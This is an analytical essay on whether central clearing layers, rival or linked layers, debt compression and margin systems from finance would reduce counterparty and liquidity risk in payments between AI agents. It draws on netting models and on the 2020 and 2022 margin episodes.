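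*√K + √(K − 1) < E[S] / E[√S]*

where E stands for the average. If every party has the same number of counterparties, the right-hand side is simply √S.

Suppose each AI agent deals with four others and has two kinds of obligation with each, such as fees and computing credits. Each kind alone would create an average exposure of $40 per counterparty. With bilateral netting across both kinds, an agent's total exposure is 4 × $40 × √2, or about $226. If a central layer takes over one kind, the agent keeps 4 × $40 = $160 of exposure on the other and adds $40 × √4 = $80 of exposure to the layer, which raises the total to $240. The condition for a central layer to reduce exposure is not met here, because √4 = 2 is less than √2 + √1 = 2.41.

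An agent with 100 counterparties does much better, with its exposure falling from $5,657 to $4,400. Clearing one kind still reduces exposure with up to 25 kinds, because √25 + √24 is 9.90, just under √100. At 25 kinds, the gain is only about $4 on a total of $20,000. With 26 kinds, clearing one slightly increases exposure.

| Counterparties per agent | Change in average exposure when a layer clears one of two kinds | Most kinds at which clearing one still helps |
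|---|---|---|
| 2 | up 21% | 1 |
| 4 | up 6% | 1 |
| 6 | down 0.4% | 2 |
| 14 | down 10% | 4 |
| 100 | down 22% | 25 |

Real financial networks are uneven, and researchers often describe them as scale-free, meaning a few hubs have many links while most members have very few. Such networks arise when newcomers prefer to deal with parties that already have many partners. In the version Garratt and Zimmerman use, each newcomer links to two parties that are already linked to each other. The average number of counterparties stays close to four however large the network grows. About half the members have two, a fifth have three and a tenth have four.

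The right-hand side of the condition then settles at 2.17, which corresponds to a K of 1.73. Clearing can split something only if there are at least two kinds, so clearing one kind always raises average exposure in a large network of this sort. With two kinds, the increase is about 3%. Adding members doesn't help, because most new members have two counterparties and so belong in the top row of the table. The hubs gain a lot, but there are too few of them to outweigh everyone else.

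Clearing does reduce the variance of exposures in these networks, and the reduction increases without limit as the network grows. The biggest exposures shrink while many small ones increase a little. A regulator who worries mainly about the hubs might accept that trade-off. Garratt (2016), in *Centralized netting in financial networks*, proves that in any uneven network, clearing that lowers the average also lowers the variance, but clearing can lower the variance without lowering the average.

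The result for scale-free networks depends heavily on newcomers having only two links. If they arrived with 20 each, the average would be about 40 counterparties, and by the same formula clearing one kind would help with at least 10 kinds. If very large hubs are common enough (a sufficiently fat tail), clearing one kind also eventually lowers average exposure for any fixed K as the network grows.

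Another common pattern has a tightly linked core and a periphery whose members deal only with the core. Garratt and Zimmerman tried a version with a tenth of the members in the core and a 10% chance of a link between any core member and any peripheral one. Clearing one kind never lowered average exposure in networks of 93 members or fewer, and in those of 29 or fewer it also raised the variance. It did help in larger networks, and the largest number of kinds at which it still helped grew roughly in line with membership.

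Garratt shows that the number of parties, N, is enough to bound the critical value of K, which lies between 1 and N²/(4(N − 1)). The upper limit is Duffie and Zhu's condition, so their fully connected market is the case most favourable to clearing, and anyone who applies their test to a network with fewer links will approve clearing too often. Garratt describes the US derivatives market of June 2010 as having 12 dealers and 6 asset classes. The upper limit for 12 dealers is 3.3, so if the classes had been equally risky and independent, clearing just one of them would not have been worthwhile under any pattern of links.

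Cont and Kokholm, who correct for unequal risks, therefore think the original condition is too pessimistic about clearing. Garratt, who corrects for missing links, thinks it is too optimistic. Both can be right, so the net effect in any particular market has to be estimated from data.

### When only some debts go through the centre

Average exposure doesn't show what happens after someone fails to pay. D'Erasmo, Erol and Ordoñez (2025), in *Unintended Consequences of Regulating Central Clearing*, model banks that have outside assets, outside debts and debts to one another. A bank that can't pay everyone has to liquidate at a loss and pay its outside creditors first, so the other banks may get nothing.

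With the same assets, the banks can then all pay their debts or all fail together, because each may be too short of money to pay unless the others pay it. This kind of collapse can happen only if the network contains a circle of debts, because otherwise at least one bank doesn't depend on the others' payments.

In the small example, three banks each have assets normally worth 4 and outside debts of 3. Each bank owes 3 to the next one around a circle and 1 to the previous one. After bilateral netting, each owes 2 to the next. A bank that receives nothing from the others therefore needs assets worth 5 to pay everyone, and a collapse is possible whenever assets are worth less than 5.

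If the banks clear only the debts of 3, those debts cancel at the clearinghouse and each bank needs 4. If they clear only the debts of 1, each bank needs 6, because the small debts were offsetting part of the large ones. Clearing everything leaves no debts between banks and removes the danger of this sort of collapse.

A second example adds three smaller banks outside the circle. Each core bank owes 2 to the next core bank and 2 to a small bank, which owes it 1 in return. With bilateral netting, each core bank owes 3 in total and needs assets worth 6. If the clearinghouse takes over the debts in only one direction between the core and small banks, no matter which, each core bank owes 4 and needs 7. Clearing both directions leaves the requirement at 6. Clearing the debts around the circle would have removed the original problem.

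D'Erasmo and colleagues then look for this pattern in regulatory data on American banks, some of it confidential. They treat JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citibank, Wells Fargo, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley as the core. These six banks centrally cleared 33% of their derivatives in 2015 and 38% in 2018, but the share slipped to 36.6% by the end of 2021. Among other banks, it rose from 19% in 2015 to 28% at the end of 2022. The six banks accounted for over 95% of the US banking sector's cleared derivatives in 2015 and just above 75% by the end of 2022.

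Circles of debt persisted among the six, with 15 in the last quarter of 2015, 6 in the last quarter of 2019 and 7 in the last quarter of 2022. The count varied between 2 and 16 during 2022. The smallest debt in a circle limits the loss that can travel all the way around it. D'Erasmo and colleagues weighted each circle by its smallest debt and found no considerable change over time.

The paper concludes that clearing rules have probably made a collapse less likely to start among the big banks but more likely to spread if it does. The first claim has better support, since the estimated range of asset values in which a self-fulfilling collapse could happen shrank after 2008, though it never closed. The second relies on the claim that clearing has split opposite debts between large and small banks. The cleared shares don't show this directly, because smaller banks could have raised theirs just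 by buying more standard swaps. The exposure figures also don't subtract collateral, which would absorb some of the losses. The examples show that more clearing can increase the danger, but the data don't show how often it has.

### What AI agents could net

Fees for accepted work are the easiest for a layer to net. It could also net standard computing credits if each credit entitles the holder to a defined amount of time on a defined type of chip and suppliers accept one another's credits. Otherwise, the layer would have to convert the credits into money at an agreed price.

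The layer can't net the work itself, such as a legal draft against a dataset. If one firm fails to deliver, the other may have a claim for money, but somebody has to decide what the missing work was worth before the layer can net that claim.

Most current agent payments leave nothing to net, because an agent using x402 pays for each request as it makes it. The seller never extends credit, and the buyer risks a few cents for a few seconds. A layer that collected these payments and netted them at the end of the day would create debts that don't exist now. It might save on fees, but those are already small. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts the network fees for 136.7 million x402 payments at about $355,583, or roughly a quarter of a cent each. Netting can reduce risk when firms let bills build up, as they commonly do for larger jobs.

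When bills do build up, the warning from finance applies only to firms that would otherwise net with each other. Agents that meet once and have no netting agreement have no netting for a central layer to split. In the earlier example, an agent with four counterparties and no netting has an exposure of 4 × 2 × $40, or $320. Clearing one of the two kinds centrally cuts that to $240. The layer would therefore help agents that are strangers to each other, which a market for agents is supposed to bring together, even though it harms long-standing partners.

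Long-standing partners could easily end up with the one-way clearing that D'Erasmo and colleagues describe. Suppose a cloud company owes a drafting firm $90 for contract work, and the drafting firm owes the cloud company $70 for computing. If they netted the two debts directly, the cloud company would owe $20. A central layer can accept the computing bill at once because a meter has recorded the usage, but it can't accept the drafting bill until somebody approves the contracts. Until then, the drafting firm owes the layer $70 and has $90 at risk if the cloud company fails. Large firms tend to sell standard services and small firms often sell bespoke ones, so the small firms would keep bearing this risk. The layer could avoid this by holding the computing bill until both bills are ready, but payment would be slower.

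The formulas also assume that balances are equally likely to run either way. That is reasonable for derivatives dealers, who buy and sell the same contracts, but many agents only buy or only sell. If 100 agents each owe a data seller $1, the buyers have nothing to offset, so the seller is owed $100 with or without a central layer. With two kinds of obligation, a formula based only on the number of counterparties would have predicted a 22% fall in the seller's exposure. Ling and colleagues found that x402 payments mostly form stars around particular operators and look little like a marketplace.

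### Finding N, K and S for agents

N should be the number of separate principals, which public data mostly don't measure. Ling and colleagues found 491,587 paying addresses and 116,781 receiving addresses on the Base blockchain between September 2025 and June 2026, but one operator can control thousands of addresses. They grouped addresses using signs such as a shared source of funds. Only 15% of the payments clearly left the payer's own group or came from a payer in no known group. There could still be more principals than groups, because a wallet company may fund the agents of many unrelated customers from one account. An accurate count would require verified ownership records.

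*The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) adds counts of agents in a public identity registry and of blockchain activity linked to MCP. Registrations and completed transactions help estimate how many agents exist and what they buy, but they don't show the unpaid bills that netting would offset.

K is partly up to the designer. A layer that clears every approved invoice in dollars combines drafts, data and computing into a single kind of obligation, while one that clears only computing bills leaves the rest outside. To apply the condition, the designer would need to know which obligations firms already net with each other and how much is usually outstanding in each. Cont and Kokholm's results suggest also measuring how much the balances vary and whether they tend to move together. If a firm's agents become busier in every market at once, its debts might well all rise together, which would favour clearing.

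S is the number of other principals with whom a principal has unsettled obligations at the same time, so counting everyone it traded with over a year would overstate S. The closest published figures are in *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (Calin, 2026), which covers 626 agents on a network where two agents must agree to trust each other before they can communicate. In February 2026, the agents had an average of about five trust links each, not counting links to themselves. One agent had 39, and 66 had none.

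A trust link is permission to talk and may never lead to a debt. Even if each link were a counterparty, the average of five per agent would not be enough to tell whether clearing one of two kinds of debt helps. Average exposure would rise by about 2% if every agent had exactly five counterparties, but would fall if the same average were spread unevenly enough. Garratt and Zimmerman's condition requires the full distribution of counterparties across agents. Because trading is one-way, the direction of each debt also matters.

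An operator that kept signed records of each job, as de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan propose, would have most of this information for its own members. It could run the ledger for a few months without netting anything and calculate what each principal had at risk every day, both with bilateral netting alone and with the layer. The calculation would then use actual debts instead of bell curves. The ledger would still leave out any opposite debts that members kept elsewhere, so the operator would have to ask about those before it started separating them from the debts they offset.

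## Several clearing layers, and netting without a guarantor

Instead of one central layer, agents could use several run by rival operators, or a service that cancels offsetting debts without guaranteeing them. Either choice reduces the dependence on a single guarantor, but agents usually lose some netting or shared protection against losses.

### Rival layers

Duffie and Zhu also proved that splitting cleared contracts between clearinghouses always leads to higher average exposure than clearing them all in one. Suppose one layer owes a firm $100, and the firm owes another layer $70. If the first layer fails, the firm can lose $100 and must still pay the $70. A single layer would owe the firm only $30. If both layers owe the firm, or the firm owes both, the number of layers makes no difference, so splitting never reduces the total at risk and sometimes increases it.

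The agent in the earlier example has 100 counterparties and two kinds of obligation, each creating an average exposure of $40 per counterparty. If one layer clears both kinds, the agent's average exposure to that layer is $40 × √2 × √100, or about $566. If two layers clear one kind each, its average exposure to them totals 2 × $40 × √100 = $800, which is 41% more. The total is also $800 if both layers clear both kinds and each has half of the agent's counterparties.

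In return, if one of the two layers fails, the agent has $400 at risk on average instead of $566, and it can keep trading through the other. A firm that could survive losing $400 but not $566 might sensibly prefer two layers, even though two operators give it twice as many chances of a failure. This assumes that the layers fail separately. If both use the same AI model to judge work, one fault could hit both, and the agent would have the full $800 at risk.

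Splitting clearing is expensive in finance too. *Central Counterparty Links and Clearing System Exposures* (Cox, Garvin and Kelly, 2013) cites an estimate that large dealers would post 25% less initial margin if three regional clearinghouses merged. Splitting can also hide risk. *Systemic Risks in CCP Networks* (Barker, Dickinson and colleagues, 2016) summarises work by Glasserman, Moallemi and Yuan on dealers who spread their positions over several clearinghouses. Each clearinghouse sees only its own part of a dealer's positions, so it underestimates the cost of selling everything off if the dealer failed. Similarly, a drafting firm could owe $5,000 at each of four layers and look like a small customer to all of them.

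Barker and colleagues also simulated two clearinghouses that shared all 101 of their members, with markets becoming more volatile after each default. Losses from defaults were unlikely to threaten a large, diversified bank, and the extra margin it had to post was usually a bigger drain on its funds. They conclude that fears of contagion through clearinghouses lack support. All of them worked for Bank of America, but a more important limitation is that the result depends on members having a lot of capital relative to their cleared business. A small legal firm that sold most of its work through agents would not.

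### Linked layers

Clearinghouses can recover some of the lost netting by linking to each other. A trade between members of different clearinghouses then becomes three contracts: one between the seller and its clearinghouse, one between the two clearinghouses, and one between the buyer and its clearinghouse. Each member can keep all its positions at its own clearinghouse, where they net. But if one clearinghouse fails, the other has to meet the obligations from trades across the link.

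Cox and colleagues, who worked at the Reserve Bank of Australia, extended Duffie and Zhu's model to find out which effect is larger. Before the link, every member belongs to both clearinghouses, and each clearinghouse handles one product. Afterwards, N₁ members move everything to one clearinghouse and N₂ move everything to the other, making N in total. If the products are equally risky and independent, the link multiplies the clearinghouses' total exposure by

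*R = (1/√2) × [1 + 2√(N₁N₂) / (N√(N − 1))]*

The 1/√2 comes from the extra netting, and the second term in the brackets is the new exposure between the clearinghouses. The link reduces total exposure if R is below 1, as it always is once either clearinghouse has five members. For two linked European clearinghouses with 71 and 159 members, R is 0.75.

The total does not show the change in who owes what. Suppose 100 firms divide evenly between two linked layers, with the same $40 figures as before. The layers' total exposure falls 22%, from about $79,600 to $61,900. But each layer's average exposure to the other layer is $2,828, five times its average exposure of $563 to a member.

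The gain also depends on members giving up their second membership. If 50 of the 100 firms stayed in both layers, total exposure would fall by about 8%, and if 90 stayed, it would rise slightly. Cox and colleagues note that some European members keep both memberships because their clients prefer particular clearinghouses. Correlation strengthened the case for clearing over bilateral netting, but it weakens the case for links, because a firm whose debts all rise together has little to offset by bringing them into one place.

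With four linked clearinghouses and 105 members, the model gives a 35% reduction. Adding a clearinghouse for the clearinghouses, which Cox and colleagues call a "meta-CCP", makes the reduction larger but puts a single institution back at the centre. They report a 46% reduction, though their formula gives about 42%.

The model leaves out contagion, so it can't show whether one clearinghouse's failure would bring down the other. In 2013, European regulators accepted links between clearinghouses for shares but not for derivatives, which last longer and carry more risk. If agents' bills are settled within days, they would be closer to shares in this respect.

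Linked clearing layers for agents would each have to accept the other's judgment of the work, a problem that linked share clearinghouses don't have. If one layer passed a bad draft, a buyer at the other would have to pay for it. Sellers would have a reason to join the more lenient layer. In the RAILS design, de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan attach the minimum grade of evidence to each obligation, so a second operator could at least check that the first had met it, but would still have to trust the first operator's verifiers.

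### Cancelling debts without a guarantor

The remaining arrangements cancel debts but leave any losses with the firms that trade. The earlier loop of three purchases can be used to compare them. The manufacturer owes the legal firm $100, the legal firm owes the data firm $60, and the data firm owes the manufacturer $40. A central layer would settle these debts by collecting $60 from the manufacturer.

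Derivatives dealers already use trade compression, in which a service cancels offsetting contracts without changing the net amount each firm owes or is owed. *Compressing over-the-counter markets* (D'Errico and Roukny, 2017) distinguishes conservative methods, which may only reduce existing debts, from non-conservative methods, which may also create new ones. In this example, a conservative method would subtract the smallest debt, $40, from all three, so the manufacturer would owe the legal firm $60 and the legal firm would owe the data firm $20. A non-conservative method would have the manufacturer owe $40 to the legal firm and $20 to the data firm. This reduces total debt to the minimum of $60, but the data firm now relies on the manufacturer, rather than the legal firm, for payment.

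D'Errico and Roukny define the excess as total debts minus that minimum, or $140 in this example. In credit default swaps traded by European firms between 2014 and 2016, the excess averaged about 75% of the total. Netting within pairs could remove around half of it, while conservative compression across the whole market could remove up to 98%. The market is full of loops because dealers trade so much with each other.

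Ordinary firms have fewer loops. In *Multilateral Clearing on Invoice Graphs*, de la Rosa Esteva and Madugula (2026) tested two methods on 133,191 Romanian invoices from 2021, worth €19.67 billion. Cancelling loops cleared 21% of the debt. A method called Byppay, which also shortens open chains, cleared 54%. Under Byppay, if A owes B and B owes C, A pays C directly. C then relies on A for payment, though it may never have dealt with A. De la Rosa Esteva and Madugula accept that a working system would need consent rules and exposure limits. They calculated the 54% by assuming that every firm takes part and none refuses a new debtor.

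Agents' debts probably look more like the invoices than the swaps, because their star-shaped payments create hardly any loops.

### What happens when there is some cash

The Cycles Protocol is a design for cancelling loops of debt on a shared ledger without a guarantor. *Deepening the Secondary Market* (Fleischman and Buchman, 2026) compares it with clearinghouse netting and examines how much debt is left when a given amount of outside cash is available.

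With no cash, Cycles gives the same result as conservative compression for the three firms, leaving $80 of debt, compared with $60 under central netting. If somebody lends the manufacturer $20, the manufacturer pays the legal firm, which uses the money to pay the data firm, so $20 of cash clears $40 of debt.

| Outside cash | Debt left after central netting | Debt left after Cycles |
|---|---|---|
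| $0 | $60 | $80 |
| $20 | $40 | $40 |
| $40 | $20 | $20 |
| $60 | $0 | $0 |

Fleischman and Buchman found the same pattern in a network of thousands of Slovenian businesses. Clearinghouse netting had a distinct advantage when there was no cash, but it quickly disappeared as they added some. This is because the same cash can pay several firms in turn along a chain of debts. Central netting has already removed those chains, so each dollar added afterwards clears only one dollar of debt.

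The comparison is fair for unpaid bills, but it doesn't measure losses. Whoever supplies the $20 is lending to the manufacturer and loses the money if the manufacturer fails. In the model's clearinghouse case, the cash comes from a default fund, which normally exists to cover failed members, not to pay routine bills. Fleischman and Buchman, whose company is developing Cycles, say it should complement clearinghouses because it offers no margin, guarantee or shared fund.

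It could also cancel debts that run between separate clearinghouses. In their example, trader A owes $100 to one clearinghouse, which owes $100 to trader B, who owes $100 to a second clearinghouse, which owes $100 to A. Neither clearinghouse can see the loop, so the traders need $200 in cash between them. Cancelling all four debts at once requires no cash. Rival clearing layers for agents could recover some netting this way without guaranteeing one another's debts.

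Before a debt enters Cycles, debtor and creditor must both confirm it and agree that its cancellation will be legally binding. Fleischman and Buchman warn that clearing capacity can disappear when firms dispute or delay their invoices. Among agents that share a model, a failure of that model could cause this suddenly, because each rejected bill would break any loop it belonged to.

### Returning failed trades to the original pair

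*TradeMech* (Aronoff, Townsend and Virza, 2026) tries to net debts as fully as a central layer does while leaving counterparties unchanged. It divides the debts into loops and chains. The three purchases become a $40 loop, a $20 chain from the manufacturer through the legal firm to the data firm, and a single $40 debt from the manufacturer to the legal firm. Nobody pays anything on the loop. On the chain, the manufacturer pays the data firm directly.

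Non-conservative compression produces the same payments, but TradeMech treats a failure differently. The manufacturer must first lock its $60 in escrow. If it locks only the $40 for the legal firm, the missing $20 becomes an ordinary debt to the legal firm again, and the legal firm has to lock $20 for the data firm. If the legal firm can't, that $20 also becomes an ordinary debt again, owed by the legal firm to the data firm. The data firm therefore never has to rely on the manufacturer.

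The table shows what happens in each case if the manufacturer pays nothing at all.

| Arrangement | Debts or payments after netting | If the manufacturer pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No netting | $100, $60 and $40 | Legal firm is short $100 and still owes $60 |
| Central layer with a guarantee | $60 in, $60 out | Layer covers the $60 |
| Conservative compression, or Cycles without cash | $60 to legal firm, $20 to data firm | Legal firm is short $60 and still owes $20 |
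| Non-conservative compression | $40 to legal firm, $20 to data firm, both from the manufacturer | Legal firm is short $40, data firm is short $20 |
| TradeMech | The same two payments, through escrow | Legal firm is short $60 and still owes $20 |

With TradeMech, the same firms bear the risk, but the amount can change. Cancelling the loop, for example, cuts the legal firm's possible loss from $100 to $60. Aronoff and colleagues prove that the method achieves the maximum netting, but they don't test it on market data. It also works only for one or two interchangeable things, such as money and a security, so it couldn't net legal drafts either. Firms would still depend on an operator to gather the trades, run the algorithm and hold the escrow, even though the operator guaranteed nothing.

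### Gains and losses for an agent economy

| Arrangement | Netting | Loss-sharing | Privacy | Speed | If one part fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One guaranteeing layer | Most | Among all members | Operator sees everything | Quick once the work is judged | All clearing stops |
| Separate layers | Less | Within each layer | Each operator sees its own part | The same | Other layers continue |
| Linked layers | Close to one layer, if members consolidate | Within each layer, with some losses crossing the link | Operators share what crosses the link | Slower if they must agree on judgments | Others continue but may take on losses |
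| Compression | Loops only, unless firms accept new debtors | None | Provider sees submitted contracts | Periodic rounds, with approval | Debts stay as they were |
| Cycles | Loops, plus chains when there is cash | None | Encrypted, by design | As soon as a loop exists | Debts stay, but fewer cancel |
| TradeMech | Most, for interchangeable things | None | Operator sees the trades | Waits for escrow and repeats after failures | Unfunded trades return to the original pair |

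Compression takes time because the provider sends a proposed solution to every client and may have to revise it several times. Software agents could approve proposals in seconds, though their principals might not want them to accept new debtors that quickly.

Cycles would use cryptographic proofs and secure hardware to keep the details of each debt private. This would suit a manufacturer that doesn't want rivals to know which suppliers its agents use. Fleischman and Buchman's evidence comes from an older, simpler system in Slovenia, so it doesn't show whether the privacy design works.

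The lack of loss-sharing matters less for small jobs, where each firm can absorb an unpaid bill, than for a firm with one large customer. Such a firm could buy separate cover, as the Agentic Risk Standard proposes, and use set-off for netting, so one institution doesn't have to provide both.

### How decentralised these systems stay

De la Rosa Esteva and Madugula argue that local methods can grow larger than central ones because each step involves only three firms and no firm has to disclose all its suppliers. However, clearing debts locally doesn't make the debts themselves less concentrated. In their Romanian data, one firm owed money to 6,050 of the other 11,724 firms, while at least half the firms owed nobody. The median debt between two firms was about €2,232 and the mean was €1.33 million.

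Fleischman and Buchman tested what happens when important firms leave. The Slovenian system includes finance companies that fund debtors and collect invoices. In 111 monthly rounds between 2016 and 2025, these companies accounted for an average of 12.8% of the debt that firms submitted. Removing them cut the amount cleared by 55.5%. In May 2016, the amount cleared fell from €25.6 million to €13.4 million.

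The test identifies the finance companies partly by their round-number debts, which is only a rough guide. It also doesn't compare removing them with removing other firms that hold the same amount of debt, which would break some loops too. Still, a drop more than four times as large as the share removed suggests that the system relied heavily on a few participants. Even with the finance companies present, it cleared only about 7% of the roughly €381 million of debts that firms submitted in May 2016.

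The failure of a hub in a set-off network is less dangerous than the failure of a guarantor. The hub's own trading partners may lose money and other firms lose some chances to cancel debts, but those firms' claims on one another survive. A failed guarantor owes money to members all over the market.

Operators also tend to become concentrated. D'Errico and Roukny describe the list of compression providers as limited and name five of the most active. Netting encourages this concentration because a firm can offset more at the layer where most of its partners already are, and each firm that joins makes that layer more attractive to the next. Open standards would make it easier to leave a layer, but they wouldn't remove the 41% penalty in the example of two equal layers. Links between layers would remove much of that penalty, but the largest operator would have to agree to them and would have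 the least to gain.

Byppay could move the concentration of risk from a central operator to a shared AI model, where it would be harder to see. De la Rosa Esteva and Madugula suggest that software agents could look for chains to shorten, ask for consent and check the limits. If most of those agents ran on the same model, thousands of firms could accept the same bad debtor on the same afternoon.

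## Collateral and sudden demands for cash

A layer that guarantees debts needs collateral from its members. This creates a risk because a member that could pay everything it owes by the end of the year may still be unable to find cash within hours.

*Central Clearing and Systemic Liquidity Risk* (King, Nesmith and colleagues, 2022) explains that clearing turns credit exposure into liquidity exposure. A bank with an uncleared swap worries about whether its counterparty will still be solvent in two years. Once the swap goes through a clearinghouse, the bank has to worry about having enough cash, because variation margin is sometimes due within an hour of the call. If it misses a payment, the clearinghouse will probably declare it in default. In return, the bank can see the risk it faces, because margin calls depend on market prices rather than another firm's hidden finances.

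Suppose a power company uses cleared futures to sell 1 million megawatt-hours of next year's electricity in advance at €100 each. If the price rises to €300, the company owes €200 million in variation margin almost immediately. It will recover the money by selling its electricity at €300, but only over the course of next year, so it could run out of cash and go bust even though the price rise has left it no poorer.

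### How initial margin follows volatility

Initial margin stays at the clearinghouse, so an increase takes cash from both sides of a trade, whereas variation margin passes from the losers to the winners.

Clearinghouses ask for enough to cover the loss from closing out a failed member's contracts, by selling or hedging them, at least 99% of the time. If price changes follow a bell curve, the calculation is

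*initial margin = 2.33 × daily volatility × √(days to close out) × size of position*

The figure 2.33 comes from the bell curve, where only 1% of outcomes fall more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average. Real models are more elaborate, partly because extreme price changes are more common than a bell curve implies, but they respond to volatility in much the same way.

Suppose a clearinghouse has ten buyers and ten sellers, each with a $100 million position. Daily volatility is 1% and closing out takes two days, so each member posts about $3.3 million. Then volatility doubles to 2%, and each member's requirement doubles to $6.6 million on the same day. The price also falls by 2% that day, so each buyer owes $2 million in variation margin and has to find $5.3 million in total. Each seller has made $2 million but still has to find $1.3 million. The clearinghouse ends the day with $66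 million more than it started with.

The clearing layer asks for more margin because, if it left the requirement at $3.3 million, the chance of a failed member's losses exceeding its margin would rise from 1% to about 12%.

How much margin rises in volatile markets depends heavily on how much price history the model uses. If prices are three times as volatile as usual for ten days, a model that gives equal weight to the last 60 trading days would raise margin by 53%, while one that uses ten years of data would raise it by less than 2%. The first model produces a sudden margin call, and the second leaves the clearinghouse thinly covered for as long as the volatility lasts. Regulators call the tendency of margin to rise in bad times procyclicality.

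Pirrong's *A Bill of Goods* describes how one margin increase can lead to another. Members who can't afford the higher margin sell some of their positions, which pushes prices further in the same direction. This raises the model's estimate of volatility, and with it the margin members must post. Members may also sell other assets to raise cash, which spreads the trouble to markets where nothing had gone wrong.

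### March 2020

The post-2008 system faced its first big test when Covid-19 reached financial markets in early 2020. The fullest account is *Review of margining practices* (BCBS, CPMI and IOSCO, 2022), which draws on surveys of clearinghouses and their users by the international committees on bank supervision, payment systems and securities regulation. Daily variation margin calls rose from about $25 billion in February to $140 billion on 9 March and exceeded $100 billion on five more days that month. Initial margin requirements rose by roughly $300 billion, or 40%.

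The committees also asked clearinghouses to recalculate margin as though nobody had traded since the start of March. The recalculated margin rose about as much as actual margin did, so volatility and the models' response to it caused most of the increase. Some of the largest clearinghouses raised requirements by more than 50% within five days, and a few small ones by more than 150%.

Members and clearinghouses have emphasised different parts of this record. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, calculated that initial margin at ten large clearinghouses grew from $563.6 billion to $833.9 billion in the first quarter of 2020, and that requirements for some benchmark contracts more than doubled. LCH's *Stability during market uncertainty* puts the peak increase at its interest rate swap service at 11%, mostly because members had taken on new positions. Both accounts fit the committees'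 figures, which show that requirements rose by around 20% at clearinghouses for interest rate swaps and currency contracts, by 62% for exchange-traded derivatives such as futures, and by more than 300% for shares.

By comparison, the initial margin that regulators require on uncleared derivatives hardly moved, averaging $47.5 billion a day in February and $50.7 billion in March, because the industry's standard model is designed to respond slowly to volatility. But dealers reported that one-day price changes exceeded this margin on over 5% of occasions in March, compared with less than 1% in February, and the average shortfall rose from under $5 million to over $100 million. No large dealer failed, so nobody had to absorb those shortfalls.

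The cleared markets also got through March without a major default, but King and colleagues warn that the episode understates the danger because central banks were pumping money into the financial system and clearinghouses never had to draw on their credit lines. They worry that each clearinghouse tests its own access to cash while the same few banks supply cash to most of them, though they don't conclude that the world would be better off without clearing. In one survey, each of the 11 biggest members belonged to at least 16 of 26 large clearinghouses.

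### Energy and nickel in 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the strain fell on a narrower group. Wendt (2023) said in a speech for ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, that margin calls hit companies outside finance particularly hard. Banks can usually borrow from one another or from a central bank, but a utility relies mainly on its own cash and credit lines. The World Federation of Exchanges' *Clearing Commodity Markets and Financial Stability* reports that EU and UK commodity clearinghouses asked for an extra €18 billion on the day of the invasion and €29 billion at the August peak.

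The Bank for International Settlements found in a 2023 bulletin on European gas and electricity that initial margins tended to rise by more than prices did, and that several governments set up emergency lending. Some traders and commercial users reportedly cut back their hedging, which left them more exposed to price swings. Others borrowed to meet margin calls. Furtuna, Grassi and colleagues (2022) pointed out in the European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* that these responses can move credit risk from the cleared market to the firms' lenders, or to counterparties in markets that require less collateral.

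The price of nickel on the London Metal Exchange nearly quadrupled in three trading days in March 2022, and the resulting margin calls threatened to put 12 of the clearinghouse's 45 members into default (Heilbron, *Central clearing and trade cancellation*, 2024). Three members had already missed margin calls on 7 March, according to Kitco's *LME defends its March nickel decision, cites $20 billion 'death spiral'* (2022). The next morning the exchange suspended trading and cancelled eight hours of trades.

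The exchange said that the prices reached that morning would have required a margin call of $19.75 billion, ten times the previous record. Mining Weekly's *LME says it saved nickel market from $20bn 'death spiral'* quotes the clearinghouse's chief executive at the time, who feared that dealing with the first defaults would cause more. The hedge fund Elliott, which had lost profitable trades, argued that the clearinghouse could have used the previous day's closing price instead, which would have meant a call of $570 million according to Engineering News' *LME had options to avoid quashing nickel trades*. The High Court sided with the exchange in November 2023. The choice of price determined whether the call was one that members could probably have met or one that might have ruined several of them.

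### What the later reforms changed

During the 2022 crisis, the EU temporarily let non-financial members of clearinghouses post bank guarantees with no collateral behind them. *Margin dynamics in centrally cleared commodities markets in 2022* (BCBS, CPMI and IOSCO, 2023) surveyed 12 clearinghouses. Since March 2020, four had widened the range of collateral they accepted, and six said they sometimes overrode their margin models by hand.

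A broader response came in January 2025 with BCBS, CPMI and IOSCO's *Transparency and responsiveness of initial margin in centrally cleared markets* (2025), which contains ten proposals. According to The Asian Banker's summary, *BCBS, CPMI, IOSCO releases report on initial margin transparency*, the consultation draft asked clearinghouses to provide simulators to let members and clients estimate future margin. Clearinghouses would also publish their rules for overriding their models, and members would tell their clients more about the margin they charge. Two companion reports cover variation margin and uncleared markets.

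These proposals take effect only as national regulators or clearinghouses adopt them. IOSCO (2025) said the standard-setting bodies would consider how best to implement them, and in late 2026 the BIS still listed the January 2025 text as current. The proposals mainly aim to make calls easier to predict. That would have helped in 2020, when only 46% of the surveyed members and brokers could estimate a call before it arrived, but calls can be just as large even when they are predictable.

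### Escrow, balances and stakes

AI agents already use several substitutes for margin, some of which never lead to a sudden demand for cash. An agent that pays for each request from a prepaid balance owes nothing afterwards. A buyer who has put the whole fee in escrow has none of it left to pay during the job. But the money sits idle from the moment the buyer commits it.

The stake that an agent's side posts as collateral for a job is closer to initial margin. In the Agentic Risk Standard, the underwriter sets the stake before the job starts and requires more when the estimated chance of failure is higher. In RAILS, by De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, a job can pause while the layer recalculates the job's margin. Their company's public ratings of AI models can also be used in the checks before a job begins.

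Neither design specifies that a worse rating for a model would raise the stake of every agent running on it. But this would be an obvious step for a layer that sets stakes by reliability, since the model is one of the few things known about a new agent.

The failure of the broker MF Global is a small precedent from finance. Two rating agencies downgraded the firm in the week of 24 October 2011. King and colleagues describe how LCH then added surcharges that roughly doubled the firm's initial margin on some of its trades. MF Global couldn't meet the calls, which came to more than $500 million, and it failed. LCH was protecting itself against a firm that did turn out to be weak, but its calls contributed to the timing of the failure. MF Global was only one member, whereas a downgrade of a popular model would affect thousands of agents at once.

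### When a popular model loses its rating

Suppose 10,000 agents run on the same model. Each has ten unfinished jobs worth $100 each, has staked $40 on every job, and keeps another $100 spare. The layer then detects a weakness in the model, so it raises its estimate of the chance of failure from 10% to 20% and the required stake on each job from $40 to $60. Each agent now owes another $200. Together they owe $2 million but have only $1 million spare.

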